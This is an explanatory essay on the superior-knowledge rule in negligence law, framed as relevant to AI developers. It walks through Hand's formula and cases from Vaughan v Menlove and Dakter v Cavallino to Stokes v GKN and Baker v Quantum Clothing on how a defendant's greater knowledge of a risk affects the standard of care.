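# Superior and internal knowledge and the standard of care for AI developers

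## Negligence and the defendant who knows more than most

Negligence is the branch of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) under which people must pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Courts in the United States, England and other common-law countries judge carelessness against a standard of care, which is how a reasonable person would act in the defendant's circumstances, including what the defendant knew. Under the superior-knowledge rule, someone with more than ordinary knowledge or skill must act as a reasonable person with that knowledge or skill would. Judges developed the rule in cases about doctors, employers and drivers. It now matters for AI developers because their staff may have test results and incident records that nobody outside the company has seen.

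A person who sues in negligence has to prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Every driver, for example, owes other road users a duty to take care. A driver who skids into another car in the rain breached that duty if a reasonable driver would have gone more slowly. The breach caused the collision if the cars would not have hit each other at the slower speed, and the other driver's injuries are the damage. The claim fails if any element is missing, however bad the driving was. A defendant's knowledge matters mainly to breach.

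### How courts judge breach

A defendant can take reasonable care without removing every risk. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an open torts textbook, reprints *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), in which a water company's street apparatus had worked well for 25 years until an exceptional frost forced a joint apart and flooded a house. Baron Alderson defined negligence as omitting something that a reasonable person would do, or doing something that a prudent and reasonable person would not. The company won because it had guarded against the frosts that experience would lead prudent people to expect.

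Judge Learned Hand later expressed the balance as an algebraic formula in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The case arose in January 1944, when a tier of barges broke away from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had adjusted the mooring lines. A tanker's propeller punctured one of the barges, the Anna C, which sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left 21 hours before the tier broke loose. The barge's owner sought compensation, and the court had to decide whether the owner had been careless too.

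Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables, and that an owner who omits a precaution is liable when

B < P × L

P is the probability that the harm will happen (here, that the barge will break away), L is the gravity of the injury if it does, and B is the burden of adequate precautions, which includes inconvenience as well as money. P was substantial because the wartime harbor was crowded and tugs were shifting barges in and out all day. Hand accepted that a bargee could not be confined to the barge, but thought it fair to require him aboard during daylight working hours. The owner was therefore at fault. A bargee on board could not have stopped the tier from breaking loose, because the tug's men would have ignored him, but he could have called for the pumps. The owner therefore recovered in full for the collision but only two thirds of the loss from the sinking.

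Judges rarely have real numbers to put into the formula, and according to the CALI chapter, a low burden of precautions does not automatically make a defendant negligent. The three variables are still standard, and they appear in section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which is quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*. A Restatement is a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors. It does not bind courts, but they often follow it. Section 3 refers to the "foreseeable" likelihood and severity of harm, so P and L are estimates that somebody could have made beforehand from the information available.

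A defendant's knowledge affects the probability of injury it should use in the formula. Suppose a machine could cause a $10 million injury and a guard would cost $50,000. If the published literature puts the chance of injury at 1 in 1,000, the probability times the loss (P × L) is $10,000, and a manufacturer relying on that literature can reasonably leave the guard off. Suppose a second manufacturer's own tests put the chance at 1 in 50. Its P × L is $200,000, four times the price of the guard, so under the same formula it is negligent if it sells the same machine without one.

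### Actual and constructive knowledge

A defendant's knowledge can be actual or constructive. Actual knowledge is what the defendant knew at the time, which for a company means what it knew through its people and records. Constructive knowledge is what the defendant ought to have known, whether or not it did. A car owner whose mechanic has warned that the brakes are likely to fail has actual knowledge of the danger. The CALI chapter uses this example and suggests that an owner who then puts off a cheap repair is probably negligent. An owner who has driven for months with a grinding noise and never had it checked may have only constructive knowledge, but a court can hold that against the owner too, because a reasonable owner would have found out.

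A plaintiff proves constructive knowledge with journals, trade practice and expert testimony about what a competent person would have discovered, and actual knowledge with memos, test logs and the testimony of the people who wrote them. A plaintiff who can prove actual knowledge need not show that anyone else in the trade knew.

### Less than ordinary knowledge is no excuse

Constructive knowledge sets a floor, and the classic authority is the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), which Open Casebook's *Negligence* reprints in full. Menlove had built a hay rick near the edge of his land, close to two of Vaughan's cottages. Damp hay can heat up and catch fire by itself. People warned Menlove about the rick for five weeks, and when someone advised him to take it down, he said that "he would chance it." His stock was insured. He cut a chimney through the rick, which may have made things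 worse. The rick caught fire, and the fire spread through his barn and stables to the cottages, which it destroyed.

Menlove lost before a jury and asked for a new trial. His lawyer argued that the jurors should have considered whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, and that if he had, he should not be liable for the misfortune of lacking "the highest order of intelligence." Chief Justice Tindal refused the request because liability based on each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual." The court kept the standard of the caution that a person of ordinary prudence would use.

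Oliver Wendell Holmes defended this approach in *The Common Law* (1881), in a passage that Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard* reproduces. He wrote that courts cannot precisely measure an individual's abilities, and that people who live together need a certain average of conduct from one another in any case. He added that a man born hasty and awkward harms his neighbors as much as one who is careless by choice.

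Menlove was aware of the danger, however. The plaintiff's pleading alleged that he knew the state of the rick, and Justice Park thought that after five weeks of warnings there was no reason to disturb the verdict "unless it were to increase the damages." The court could therefore have based its decision on his actual knowledge, but later courts took from the case the wider point that he would have been liable even if he had been too dull to understand the warnings.

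American courts still generally ignore a person's below-average judgment, knowledge or skill, as a comment to section 12 of the *Restatement (Third)* notes. A 1989 Idaho decision, for example, refused to lower the standard for inexperience. Courts make exceptions for children and people with physical disabilities, and many make some allowance for a mentally disabled plaintiff whose own carelessness is in issue. *Personalizing Negligence Law* (Ben-Shahar and Porat, 2016) describes the treatment of special skill, knowledge and intelligence outside those groups as for the most part "a one-way street." Courts will count extra knowledge against a defendant but will not excuse a lack of it.

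### More than ordinary knowledge counts

The usual American wording of the superior-knowledge rule comes from two Restatement provisions, both of which appear in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015). Under section 289(b) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a person must recognize that conduct endangers others if a reasonable person would do so while using "such superior attention, perception, memory, knowledge, intelligence, and judgment as the actor himself has." Comment m, an official note to the section, explains that the reasonable-person standard sets a minimum for these qualities. Anyone who has more must use the surplus reasonably in the circumstances, and the standard becomes "that of a reasonable man with such superior attributes."

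Section 12 of the *Restatement (Third)*, from 2010, applies to all of the defendant's conduct and covers skill as well as knowledge. Where a person has more of either than most others do, "these skills or knowledge are circumstances to be taken into account" in deciding whether the person behaved with reasonable care. Under comment a, extra skills do not raise the standard above reasonable care and are "a mere circumstance for the jury to consider." Sections 289(b) and 12 have much the same effect for a defendant who knows about a hidden danger. Section 289(b) defeats the argument that an ordinary person would have seen no risk, and section 12 then lets the jury ask what a careful person who did see it would have done. English judges apply a similar rule to employers, using the wording of *Stokes v. GKN*, a 1968 case about a factory doctor who knew of a cancer risk.

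American courts have applied the rule inconsistently. Ben-Shahar and Porat cite a 1968 New York decision that required a doctor to use whatever superior knowledge he had, and a 1978 Massachusetts decision that took a hockey coach's long experience into account. They contrast these with a 1974 Maryland decision that approved an instruction not to hold a professional racing driver to a higher standard, and a 1983 Wyoming decision that took the same view of a truck driver with more than ten years of driving experience. Part of the conflict may be over words, since a judge who refuses to tell a jury about a "higher standard" has not necessarily told it to disregard what the driver knew.

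### The truck driver in *Dakter v. Cavallino*

The Wisconsin case depended on that ambiguity. In May 2008, Ronald Dakter turned left at an intersection in Elroy, and his car collided with an oncoming 65-foot semi-trailer truck. The truck's driver, Dale Cavallino, held a commercial license and had driven such trucks for 31 years. Dakter was badly hurt and sued.

Both sides agreed before trial that the standard was ordinary care. They disagreed about whether the jury should hear what professional truck drivers know, and the trial judge let the evidence in. A retired driving instructor testified that, according to every accepted textbook and video, truck drivers should cut their speed by a third on wet pavement, which Cavallino had not done. He added that a truck with an empty trailer, like Cavallino's, takes longer to stop. A safety consultant said that Cavallino had followed the vehicle ahead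 too closely and had entered the intersection too fast for the rain. The defense's consultant answered that driving as slowly as the official standards require can be dangerous because other motorists do not expect it.

The judge then told the jurors that Cavallino owed the "care, skill, and judgment" of a reasonable truck driver, taking into account the learning and experience of drivers who hold commercial licenses. The jury put 65 percent of the fault on Cavallino and 35 percent on Dakter, and assessed damages at about $1.1 million for Dakter and $63,366 for his wife. Cavallino appealed, arguing that this instruction held him to a heightened standard.

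The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the instruction. Justice Abrahamson's majority opinion found that the parties had conflated two rules. The superior-knowledge rule requires a person with special knowledge or skill to use the care of a reasonable person who has it. The profession-or-trade principle requires a person working in a profession or trade to use the care of a reasonable member of it. A badly trained trucker who has never heard of the one-third rule for wet roads has no superior knowledge on that point, but the profession-or-trade principle still applies to him, because a reasonable trucker would have known the rule. The principle works as a kind of constructive knowledge for occupations and sets a higher minimum standard than the one for the general public.

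The rules combine when an expert knows more than fellow experts. A doctor must know what competent doctors know, and one who has learned something other doctors have not must use that too. Ordinary medical practice is no defense for failing to use it. The majority took the doctor example from Dan Dobbs's treatise on torts, which extends the principle to any kind of skill or experience. The same would be true of a trucker who had found out that his rig pulled to the left when the brakes were wet. No license examiner would expect him to know this, but once he did, he would have to drive accordingly.

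Cavallino also argued that truck driving was not a profession and that he had not been providing Dakter with a service. The majority replied that the principle covers any occupation that requires acquired learning and an aptitude developed through special training, and noted that the Restatement's examples include plumbers and blacksmiths. In *A Review of the Superior Knowledge Rule in Wisconsin*, an article for defense lawyers, Ian Hackett finds this decision hard to reconcile with *Racine County v. Oracular Milwaukee* (2009). In that case, a state appeals court held that computer consultants are not professionals for the purposes of a malpractice claim, because the state does not license them and no enforceable code of ethics governs them. But *Oracular* concerned who can face a claim for professional malpractice, while the superior-knowledge rule is part of ordinary negligence and does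 not depend on professional status, so it can apply to an unlicensed software engineer who knows of a defect.

### Why the standard remains ordinary care

The majority insisted that neither rule raises the standard of care. It adopted Dobbs's formulation that a judge may tell jurors that a reasonable person uses the special knowledge he has, but may not tell them that such a person is held to a higher standard.

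Two other cases show the difference between a higher standard of care and an ordinary standard that requires more of some people. In *Wood v. Groh* (2000), which Open Casebook also reprints, a teenager took a handgun from his father's locked cabinet and accidentally shot a girl at a party. The trial judge had instructed the jury on reasonable care, but the Kansas Supreme Court ordered further proceedings because Kansas requires the highest degree of care of people who own or control firearms. Under that higher standard, reasonable precautions are not enough. In *Smith v. Sneller* (1942), a Pennsylvania case, a nearly blind salesman without a cane walked into an open trench. The court applied the ordinary standard but still required more of him than of a sighted pedestrian, because someone who cannot see needs a cane, a dog or a companion to be as careful as everyone else. The trucker's position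 in *Dakter* is like the salesman's. Because he knows more about stopping distances, reasonable care requires him to slow down where a layman might not think of it, but he can still defend himself by showing that he used his knowledge sensibly.

Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that the instruction implied a separate standard for truckers and so misstated the law, although she considered the error harmless. In her view, truckers share the road with other motorists and owe the same care, unlike doctors or lawyers, who need special skills to enter their professions. The majority conceded that the instruction could perhaps have been clearer, but relied on the surrounding instructions, which repeated several times that ordinary care applied to everyone.

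Hackett goes further and argues that the rule in effect raises the standard, whatever courts call it. He accuses the majority of quoting selectively from *Osborne v. Montgomery*, the 1931 decision it treated as the source of Wisconsin's rule. The majority quoted a sentence requiring a person with superior knowledge to use it, but left out the final clause, which says that the court's model instruction on ordinary prudence would not apply to such a case. This is a fair criticism of the majority's history, and it weakens the claim that the *Osborne* court regarded the extra knowledge as just another circumstance. It does not help a defendant much, since on either reading of *Osborne* a person who knows more must act on that knowledge. "A higher standard" is best treated as loose shorthand, because the standard is the same for everyone, though a person who can see more of the danger usually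 has to do more to meet it.

### The objection from "ceaseless variations"

Cavallino's broadest argument was that letting a jury consider each driver's skill, experience and training makes the standard subjective and subject to "ceaseless variations." This applies Tindal's worry about the length of the foot to a defendant with more skill than most. On this argument, if the law will not lower the standard for a dull farmer, it should not raise it for an experienced trucker.

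The majority relied on the licensing rules to answer Cavallino. Federal regulations list 20 areas of knowledge that a commercial driver must master, including speed management and hazard perception, and the skills tests cover such things as keeping a safe following distance. A jury can therefore compare the driver with a known standard of knowledge and skill. This answer works well against Cavallino, but it depends mostly on the profession-or-trade principle. It is of little help with a defendant whose extra knowledge is private and not in any syllabus.

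Menlove wanted his conduct measured by his own judgment, so that an honest mistake about the danger would clear him. Under the superior-knowledge rule, the jury instead decides what a reasonable person would have done knowing what the defendant knew. A trucker who knew about wet roads has no defense just because he sincerely thought his speed was safe. What a person knew varies from case to case, but so do the weather and the width of the road, and courts make findings about such things every day.

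The asymmetry also has a practical basis. Any defendant can claim to have been slow-witted, and the claim is hard to disprove. The plaintiff, however, has to prove superior knowledge, usually from documents or the defendant's training.

Scholars have criticized the one-way rule from opposite directions. Ben-Shahar and Porat would tailor the standard both upward and downward, replacing the reasonable person with a "reasonable you" that courts would fit to each defendant's skills and riskiness using large data sets. Anthony Sebok, writing for the law review site Jotwell in 2019, would keep a single objective standard for all levels of ability. He imagines two equally trained surgeons, one who normally errs once in a thousand operations and another who errs twenty times. If the better surgeon has a bad spell and errs ten times, a rule that measured him against his own best would treat him more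 harshly than his colleague, even though his patients still fared better. Sebok sees no good reason for that. His example is persuasive about skill, because nobody performs at their best every time. It is less persuasive about a defendant who knows of a particular danger and has time to deal with it, as Menlove did for five weeks.

How far the rule applies outside work is less settled. Justice Ziegler, joined by Justice Gableman, agreed that the instruction in *Dakter* was correct, but only because Cavallino was driving a truck at the time. She wrote that giving it would have been an error if he had been driving his own car. That condition fits the profession-or-trade principle, which concerns people doing their jobs, better than it fits the superior-knowledge rule, which the majority stated for any relevant knowledge a person has. A trucker who has learned how rain lengthens stopping distances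 still knows it when he drives his own car.

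## Stokes v GKN and the factory doctor who knew of a cancer risk

The superior-knowledge rule comes up in English courts mostly in claims against employers, and judges take its wording from *Stokes v. Guest, Keen and Nettlefold (Bolts and Nuts) Ltd* (1968) (*Stokes v. GKN*). The defendant in *Stokes* was a company, and the person who knew about the danger was a doctor on its staff, whereas the truck driver in *Dakter* had learned about wet roads himself.

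### The tool-setter's illness

Mr. Stokes worked as a tool-setter at the company's factory for 15 years, according to Brightmine's *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold (Bolts and Nuts) Ltd*, a digest of the law report. Tool-setters prepare and adjust the machines that shape metal parts, and mineral oil keeps those machines cool and lubricated. The oil soaked his clothes every day and reached his skin. He died of cancer of the scrotum, and his widow sued.

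The link between oil and this cancer was already known. Workers in cotton mills had developed it from the oil on spinning machines called mules, and special regulations had covered mule spinning since 1953. For engineering works, the government relied mainly on advice. In a written answer in Hansard (1969), the official report of Parliament, a minister said that the Factory Inspectorate knew of 11 deaths from occupational scrotal cancer between 1963 and 1967, none of them in 1967. The figures include workers exposed to pitch and tar and leave out people who survived, so they do not show how likely a tool-setter was to fall ill. But they suggest that the disease was rare, given how widely engineering firms used mineral oil.

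The company employed a full-time medical officer who knew that the oil could cause the disease, and there had been an earlier case at the factory. But he did not warn the men or arrange regular medical examinations for those who worked with oil.

A warning could have saved a life because this cancer starts on the skin, where a man can notice it and a surgeon can often remove it in time. A man who has never heard of the disease may ignore a small sore or be too embarrassed to show it to anyone. In his answer, the minister listed safer oils, changes to the process, washing facilities, protective clothing and medical supervision as precautions, but he thought it most important to teach workers to recognize the hazard, keep clean and see a doctor promptly. The widow therefore had to show that a careful employer would have given warnings or examinations, and that these would probably have saved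 her husband's life. She did not have to argue that the factory should have stopped using oil.

### Swanwick's statement of principle

The judge, Mr. Justice Swanwick, drew a general test from the earlier cases, which the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) reproduces in full. The standard is that of a prudent employer who gives "positive thought" to the workers' safety, based on both what they know and what they ought to know. An employer therefore cannot wait for somebody to complain or get hurt.

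Swanwick said that an employer can follow a recognized practice that employers in similar circumstances have generally followed for a substantial period "without mishap," unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be "clearly bad." This is a sensible concession to ordinary firms, because a long record without injuries is some evidence that a practice is safe, and a small manufacturer cannot investigate every process for itself.

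Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep "reasonably abreast of it" and must not be too slow to apply it. A claim can therefore fail because of what an employer ought to have known at the time, as in the Court of Appeal's *White v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2024). Thomas White was a junior laboratory technician at a Liverpool hospital from about 1949 to 1960, and used asbestos mats under Bunsen burners. The trial judge found that the mats gave off dust for no more than 12 minutes of a working day. White died in 2020 of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. His family lost because employers, doctors and factory inspectors did not appreciate until the 1960s that such light exposure was dangerous. The court approved an earlier judge's summary that the test is what a well-informed employer would have foreseen, not "omniscient hindsight."

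Swanwick next says that an employer who "has in fact greater than average knowledge of the risks" may "be thereby obliged to take more than the average or standard precautions." The words "in fact" limit this to actual knowledge. If the hospital in *White* had run its own tests in 1955 and found that a few minutes of dust a day could kill, the general ignorance of the time would not have been a complete answer to the family's claim.

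Finally, the employer must weigh the likelihood and consequences of injury against the expense and inconvenience of the precautions, and also consider how effective they would probably be. This is close to Learned Hand's formula, but Swanwick made effectiveness a separate item. If a precaution would prevent only a fraction e of the expected harm, the comparison in Hand's notation becomes

B < e × P × L

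Suppose an employer expects a disease to cause £4,000 of harm a year at its factory. Examinations that cost £1,000 a year and catch half the cases in time would prevent £2,000 of that harm, so a prudent employer would pay for them. If they caught only one case in five, they would prevent £800 of harm, and the employer could reasonably spend the money on something else.

### Why the company lost

The company's best point was that the disease was rare. A prudent employer does not take every precaution against a remote danger, and 11 reported deaths in five years across the country is a small number. But the disease could kill, and a leaflet or a talk to the men would have cost very little. Even regular examinations were a modest step for a company that already had a doctor on the premises. In a 2018 asbestos case, Lord Justice Underhill said that "any real risk, albeit statistically small,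 of a fatal illness is significant." The Court of Appeal endorsed that approach in *White*, and it fits *Stokes* well.

The company also defended the doctor's decision as a matter of medical judgment. At the time, English courts judged a doctor's treatment of patients by the test in *Bolam v. Friern Hospital* (1957), under which a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supported what he did. Swanwick would not apply that test to a factory doctor advising his employer on safety. Such a doctor must consider cost and administration as well as medicine, and may hesitate to recommend a precaution he would favor on medical grounds alone. His advice is partly a management decision, so the court judged it by the standard for a prudent employer.

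The company could not rely on recognized practice either. Swanwick's test protects employers who follow a practice without mishap, and this factory had already had a case of the disease. Its doctor also knew more about the danger than an average engineering firm would. The outcome therefore depended mainly on the greater-knowledge part of the test and the final weighing of risk against precautions. The doctor's knowledge meant that the company had to consider the cancer risk, and the weighing showed that it should have warned and examined the men.

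The widow might have won even if the doctor had not known of the risk. The cotton regulations were 15 years old by the time of the judgment, and a court could have found that any large user of mineral oil ought to have known of the danger. But she would then have had to prove what a typical maker of nuts and bolts should have read and when, which was unnecessary because the company's medical officer already knew.

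*Stokes* also shows that greater than average knowledge need not be secret. Anyone could have looked up the cancer risk in the medical literature, but the company knew more than its competitors because it employed a doctor who had done so.

### How the doctor's knowledge became the company's

A company can know things only through its people and records, so a court needs a rule about whose knowledge counts. Treating an employee's knowledge as the company's is called attribution. The medical officer in *Stokes* was employed to advise on dangers to the workers' health. What he learned about those dangers in that job counted as the company's knowledge, whether or not any director or senior manager had heard of scrotal cancer.

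The same result follows from vicarious liability, the rule that an employer must pay for its employees' negligence in the course of their work. On that analysis, the doctor was careless in failing to warn and examine the men, so the company was liable. The two explanations overlap in *Stokes* because the person who knew of the risk also decided what to do about it. They would differ if the doctor had urged the managers to issue warnings and they had refused because of the cost. The doctor would then have done his job, and the widow's case would have been that the company itself, knowing what he had told it, acted unreasonably.

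An employer that appoints a doctor benefits from his knowledge and is responsible for how he uses it, so the company could not defend itself by saying that its managers had trusted an expert. Otherwise, a large employer could reduce its liability by delegating safety to a specialist and asking him no questions.

Outside advisers are a harder case, since a company is not normally liable for an independent contractor's negligence. But it may be at fault in choosing the contractor. Kloss (2017), in *Expert Witness*, gives the example of a company that hires a consultant on workplace hazards without checking his qualifications. If he is incompetent and his bad advice injures employees, the company is liable for its own carelessness in hiring him. If a competent consultant reports a danger, the company has actual knowledge of it once it receives the report, so no special rule is needed.

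Attribution is limited when the information is confidential. In *Hartman v. South Essex Mental Health* (2005), a care worker had told her employer's occupational health department about an earlier breakdown. The Court of Appeal refused to treat the employer as knowing what she had disclosed in confidence. That limit protects patients, and it would not have helped the company in *Stokes*, because the doctor's knowledge that oil causes cancer was general knowledge about the work, which he was free to share with everybody in the factory.

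Attributing knowledge within one company also does not settle whether that company's knowledge can be attributed to others in the same group, a question that came up in the asbestos litigation.

### What "may" leaves open

Swanwick said that an employer with greater knowledge "may" be obliged to do more, which Brightmine paraphrases as "might." The better reading is that the extra knowledge always counts when the risk is weighed against the precautions, but does not always change the result. Swanwick goes on to say that the employer "must" do this weighing, which is hard to reconcile with reading "may" as giving judges a discretion to overlook the extra knowledge.

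It might not, for several reasons. The standard precautions may already deal with the danger the employer has discovered. No effective precaution may exist, or the only one may cost far more than the harm it would prevent. Better knowledge can even show that a danger is smaller than everyone else believes. A factory doctor who had good evidence that an oil was harmless could reasonably have decided not to examine the men who used it. Section 12 of the *Restatement (Third)* has the same effect in America.

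Baker also quotes a later judge, Lady Justice Hale, who distinguished between holding that an employer should have known of a risk and holding that it should have taken certain steps. *Stokes* was an easy case on the second point because the steps were cheap and obvious. An employer whose only effective precaution is to close a production line has a much stronger argument that it was not required to do so.

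Swanwick also did not say how far above average an employer's knowledge must be, or whether a company has "knowledge" when its staff have merely formed a more worried opinion of public facts. The judges in *Baker* later disagreed about the second question.

### Mustill's gloss in *Thompson*

Swanwick's test contrasts a practice followed without mishap with one that is clearly bad. Many industrial practices fit neither description, because they regularly injure people but everyone in the trade accepts this. Mr. Justice Mustill considered one in *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers (North Shields) Ltd* (1984). The claimants were fitters and labourers who had worked for years in the shipyards of north-east England, some of them since the 1930s, and had lost hearing because of the noise. According to legalguide.ie, the litigation goes back to September 1982, when the boilermakers' union withdrew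 from a compensation scheme. Mustill heard the test cases in Newcastle in the autumn of 1983.

People had known for well over a century that loud noise causes deafness, and the armed forces had issued ear protectors to some of their members in both world wars. Yet industry took little interest in protecting its workers until after the Second World War. In 1963 the Ministry of Labour told employers in a booklet, *Noise and the Worker*, that they needed to protect workers from excessive noise. Mustill found the shipyards at fault from that year and made them pay only for later hearing loss, although much of the damage was older.

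Mustill explained the earlier years by adding a category to Swanwick's test. An employer is not liable for risks that are regarded at the time as "an inescapable feature of the industry." If knowledge or technology improves, or social attitudes change, employers may later have to deal with the same risk. Mustill admitted that no formula could fix the line between the two kinds of risk. He also said that an employer cannot escape liability just by proving that its competitors were equally negligent, because industry practice influences the standard but does not decide it.

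His best-known remark is that an employer must keep up to date, but that a court must be "slow to blame him for not ploughing a lone furrow." He applied this to employers who fail to use a known precaution against a known danger and to those who take no initiative to find facts that are not obvious. A summary of the case describes the employer he had in mind as "properly but not extraordinarily solicitous" for the workers' safety.

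The remark protects a firm that knows only what its competitors know. It gives much less protection to one that has found out more, because Mustill adopted the whole of Swanwick's statement, including the words about greater than average knowledge. In *Baker*, Lord Mance treated such knowledge as one of two exceptions to an employer's right to rely on established practice, the other being a practice that is clearly bad. A bolt manufacturer with no doctor could have argued that nobody else in the trade was examining workers for scrotal cancer and that it had no reason to be the first, but the company in *Stokes* had a reason because its medical officer knew the oil could cause the disease.

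## Baker v Quantum Clothing and what counts as greater knowledge

The *Stokes* test leaves open what counts as greater than average knowledge of a risk. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, two large companies in the knitting industry had concluded from publicly available material that the official limit on factory noise was too high. The courts had to decide whether this made them liable years earlier than companies that had relied on the limit. A lot of money depended on the answer, since there were more than 4,000 hearing-loss claims from the textile industry, according to *Textile “low level” deafness test cases*, a summary by the solicitors Thompsons.

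### The workers and the 90-decibel limit

Engineers measure factory noise in decibels, weighted to match the sensitivity of the human ear and averaged over an eight-hour day. An increase of 3 decibels doubles the sound energy, so 90 decibels carries about three times the energy of 85. Noise in this range harms hearing only after years of exposure, and some people are much more susceptible than others. An employer can therefore estimate how many of its workers will suffer hearing damage but can't tell which workers they will be.

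In 1972 the Department of Employment published a Code of Practice with a limit of 90 decibels for an eight-hour day. Employers with noisier workshops had to quieten them or, if that was impracticable, supply ear protectors. The Code described the limit as a maximum acceptable level, not a desirable one, and warned that it was "not guaranteed to remove all risk" because people vary so much. It did not estimate how many workers would lose hearing below the limit. Tables for calculating this appeared over the next four years, including an international standard in 1975 and a British one in 1976, but the British standard referred readers back to the Code for the limit. A government advisory committee reconsidered the figure in 1975 and kept it, reasoning that industry should spend its limited resources first on the workers at greatest risk.

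The European Commission proposed a limit of 85 decibels in 1982. British industry objected, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 1984. A milder directive followed in 1986, and the British government consulted on it in 1987. From January 1, 1990, new regulations required employers to make ear protectors available to workers exposed to more than 85 decibels.

Mrs. Baker started work in 1971, aged 15, at a factory in Sutton in Ashfield, Nottinghamshire, and worked there for 18 years in noise of about 85 or 86 decibels. Quantum later took over her employer's liabilities. In 2007 the trial judge, Judge Inglis, found that the noise had caused slight hearing loss and contributed a little to her tinnitus, and he valued the injury at £5,000. Hers was one of seven test claims against four companies. The other six claimants could not show that noise at work had damaged their hearing, but the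 judge still worked out when each company would have been in breach.

### What the companies' files contained

Meridian, one of the four, belonged to the Courtaulds textile group, and the courts treated the knowledge of Courtaulds' central staff as Meridian's. At the end of 1982 Courtaulds asked a Dr. Cooper to set up a noise committee. In March 1983 the committee considered a paper showing that several other countries had set a maximum of 85 decibels, and it told the division's companies to survey their factories. In the first half of that year, the group's legal department and medical officer circulated a memorandum strongly recommending ear protectors for anyone who might be exposed to 85 to 90 decibels.

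The surveys were complete by March 1984. The committee aimed to have 75 percent of the workers in the 85-to-90 decibel range accept ear protectors by mid-1985, and later raised the target to 80 percent by the end of that year. Judge Inglis found that the prospect of legislation and a growing number of deafness claims had prompted this work. Courtaulds was opposing the European proposal at the time because of its cost, but did not argue that noise at 85 decibels was harmless. Even so, the judge found that nobody at Courtaulds had tried to work out the risk to its workers at different noise levels.

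Somebody at Pretty Polly had come closer to doing so. In December 1982 its work studies department produced a memorandum, probably written by John Butler. It included a table of the percentage of workers who would suffer hearing damage, a term it did not define. At 85 decibels the figure was 1 percent after 5 years, 6 percent after 20 and 10 percent after 40. At 90 decibels the figures were 4, 16 and 21 percent, and at 80 decibels they were zero. The memorandum concluded that if the company wanted no risk at all, nobody should work in more than 80 decibels for eight hours a day. Butler circulated essentially the same table in 1985 and noted that all but one of the company's machinery areas were above 85 decibels. The percentages came from the international standard of 1975, and Butler had not measured anybody's hearing. Some of the percentages were also in a government consultation paper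 of 1981.

Quantum's predecessors had no central safety department, and each factory handled its own safety. In 1983 an insurer surveyed one of their factories, suggested ear protectors in areas above 87 decibels, and attached a guide that recommended reducing noise to 84 decibels if practicable. Pretty Polly had a guide from the same insurer with the same recommendation. But nobody at Quantum's predecessors had considered how dangerous noise below 90 decibels might be, although one manager knew of the European proposal. Guy Warwick, the smallest of the four companies, had fewer than 400 employees, and there was no evidence that anyone there had heard of the Code.

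### The dates each court chose

Judge Inglis held that an average employer could rely on the Code until the directive became generally known through the government's consultation. He accepted that the risk below 90 decibels was foreseeable all along, because the Code disclosed it. But the guidance was "official and clear," and he thought that expecting average employers to disregard it would set too high a standard. He treated Quantum and Guy Warwick as average employers, but found that Courtaulds and Pretty Polly understood the risk well enough by the beginning of 1983 that they had to act on it.

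The trial judge gave every employer about two years to measure noise, buy protectors and persuade people to wear them. The Court of Appeal thought six to nine months was enough, since by then the employers should have known which workers needed protection. It also moved Quantum into the better-informed group because its manager knew of the 1982 proposal. The UK Supreme Court reversed both changes in 2011 by three to two. The table gives the dates from which employers were liable in negligence for exposing workers to between 85 and 90 decibels.

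| Decision | Average employers | Better-informed employers | Time allowed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judge, 2007 | January 1, 1990 | Start of 1985 (Courtaulds, Pretty Polly) | About two years |
| Court of Appeal, 2009 | January 1988 | Late 1983 (Courtaulds, Pretty Polly, Quantum) | Six to nine months |
| Supreme Court majority, 2011 | January 1, 1990 | Start of 1985 (Courtaulds, Pretty Polly) | About two years |
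| Supreme Court dissents, 2011 | Late 1970s | Late 1970s | No separate period |

Mrs. Baker won in the Court of Appeal under the Factories Act 1961, which required workplaces to be safe so far as reasonably practicable. She lost in the Supreme Court because the majority judged safety under the Act by the standards of the time, which were those set by the Code.

### The trial judge's paradox

Judge Inglis found it unattractive that his ruling left companies with safety departments and medical officers worse off than those that "wallow in relative ignorance." But he considered this an inevitable consequence of a test that depends on what each employer understood. O'Leary, one of Mrs. Baker's barristers, makes the same complaint in *Factory fit*, where he suggests that after the decision employers might do well to stay ignorant of risks.

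The unfairness is smaller than it looks, because Courtaulds was not liable merely for knowing about the risk. It had two years to act, and it would have been in breach only toward workers who suffered damage from 1985 onward without having had the chance to use ear protectors. Its committee's first target date was mid-1985, so the company was only a little behind the judge's timetable. An employer that discovers a danger and deals with it promptly is not liable at all. Some unfairness remains, because Guy Warwick could expose its workers to the same noise until 1990 without being negligent.

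### Lord Mance: fresh knowledge or a different view

Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment, thought that Judge Inglis had misapplied *Stokes*. He agreed that an employer should do more if its extra resources or diligence "lead to relevant fresh knowledge," but in his view Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had acquired none. The state of knowledge about noise in the knitting industry had hardly changed since the early 1970s, and the judge had relied on published material that any employer could have obtained. Mrs. Baker's counsel, who wanted every employer held to the same earlier date, had accepted that no amount of research would have revealed anything more about the risk.

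According to Lord Mance, the two companies differed from their competitors only in taking a stricter view of what to do about a known risk. He used Mustill's remark in *Thompson* about the lone furrow to criticise the trial judge's approach, which "positively blames them for ploughing a lone furrow but not doing so deeply enough." Mustill had also allowed for changes in social awareness, but Lord Mance took him to mean changes that raise the standard for employers generally, not for a single company because it is more conscientious than the rest.

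The older law offers a good argument for this. Menlove's honest belief that his hay rick was safe enough did not excuse him, so it would be odd if a company's honest belief that a risk was too high made it negligent when a prudent employer with the same facts would have accepted the risk.

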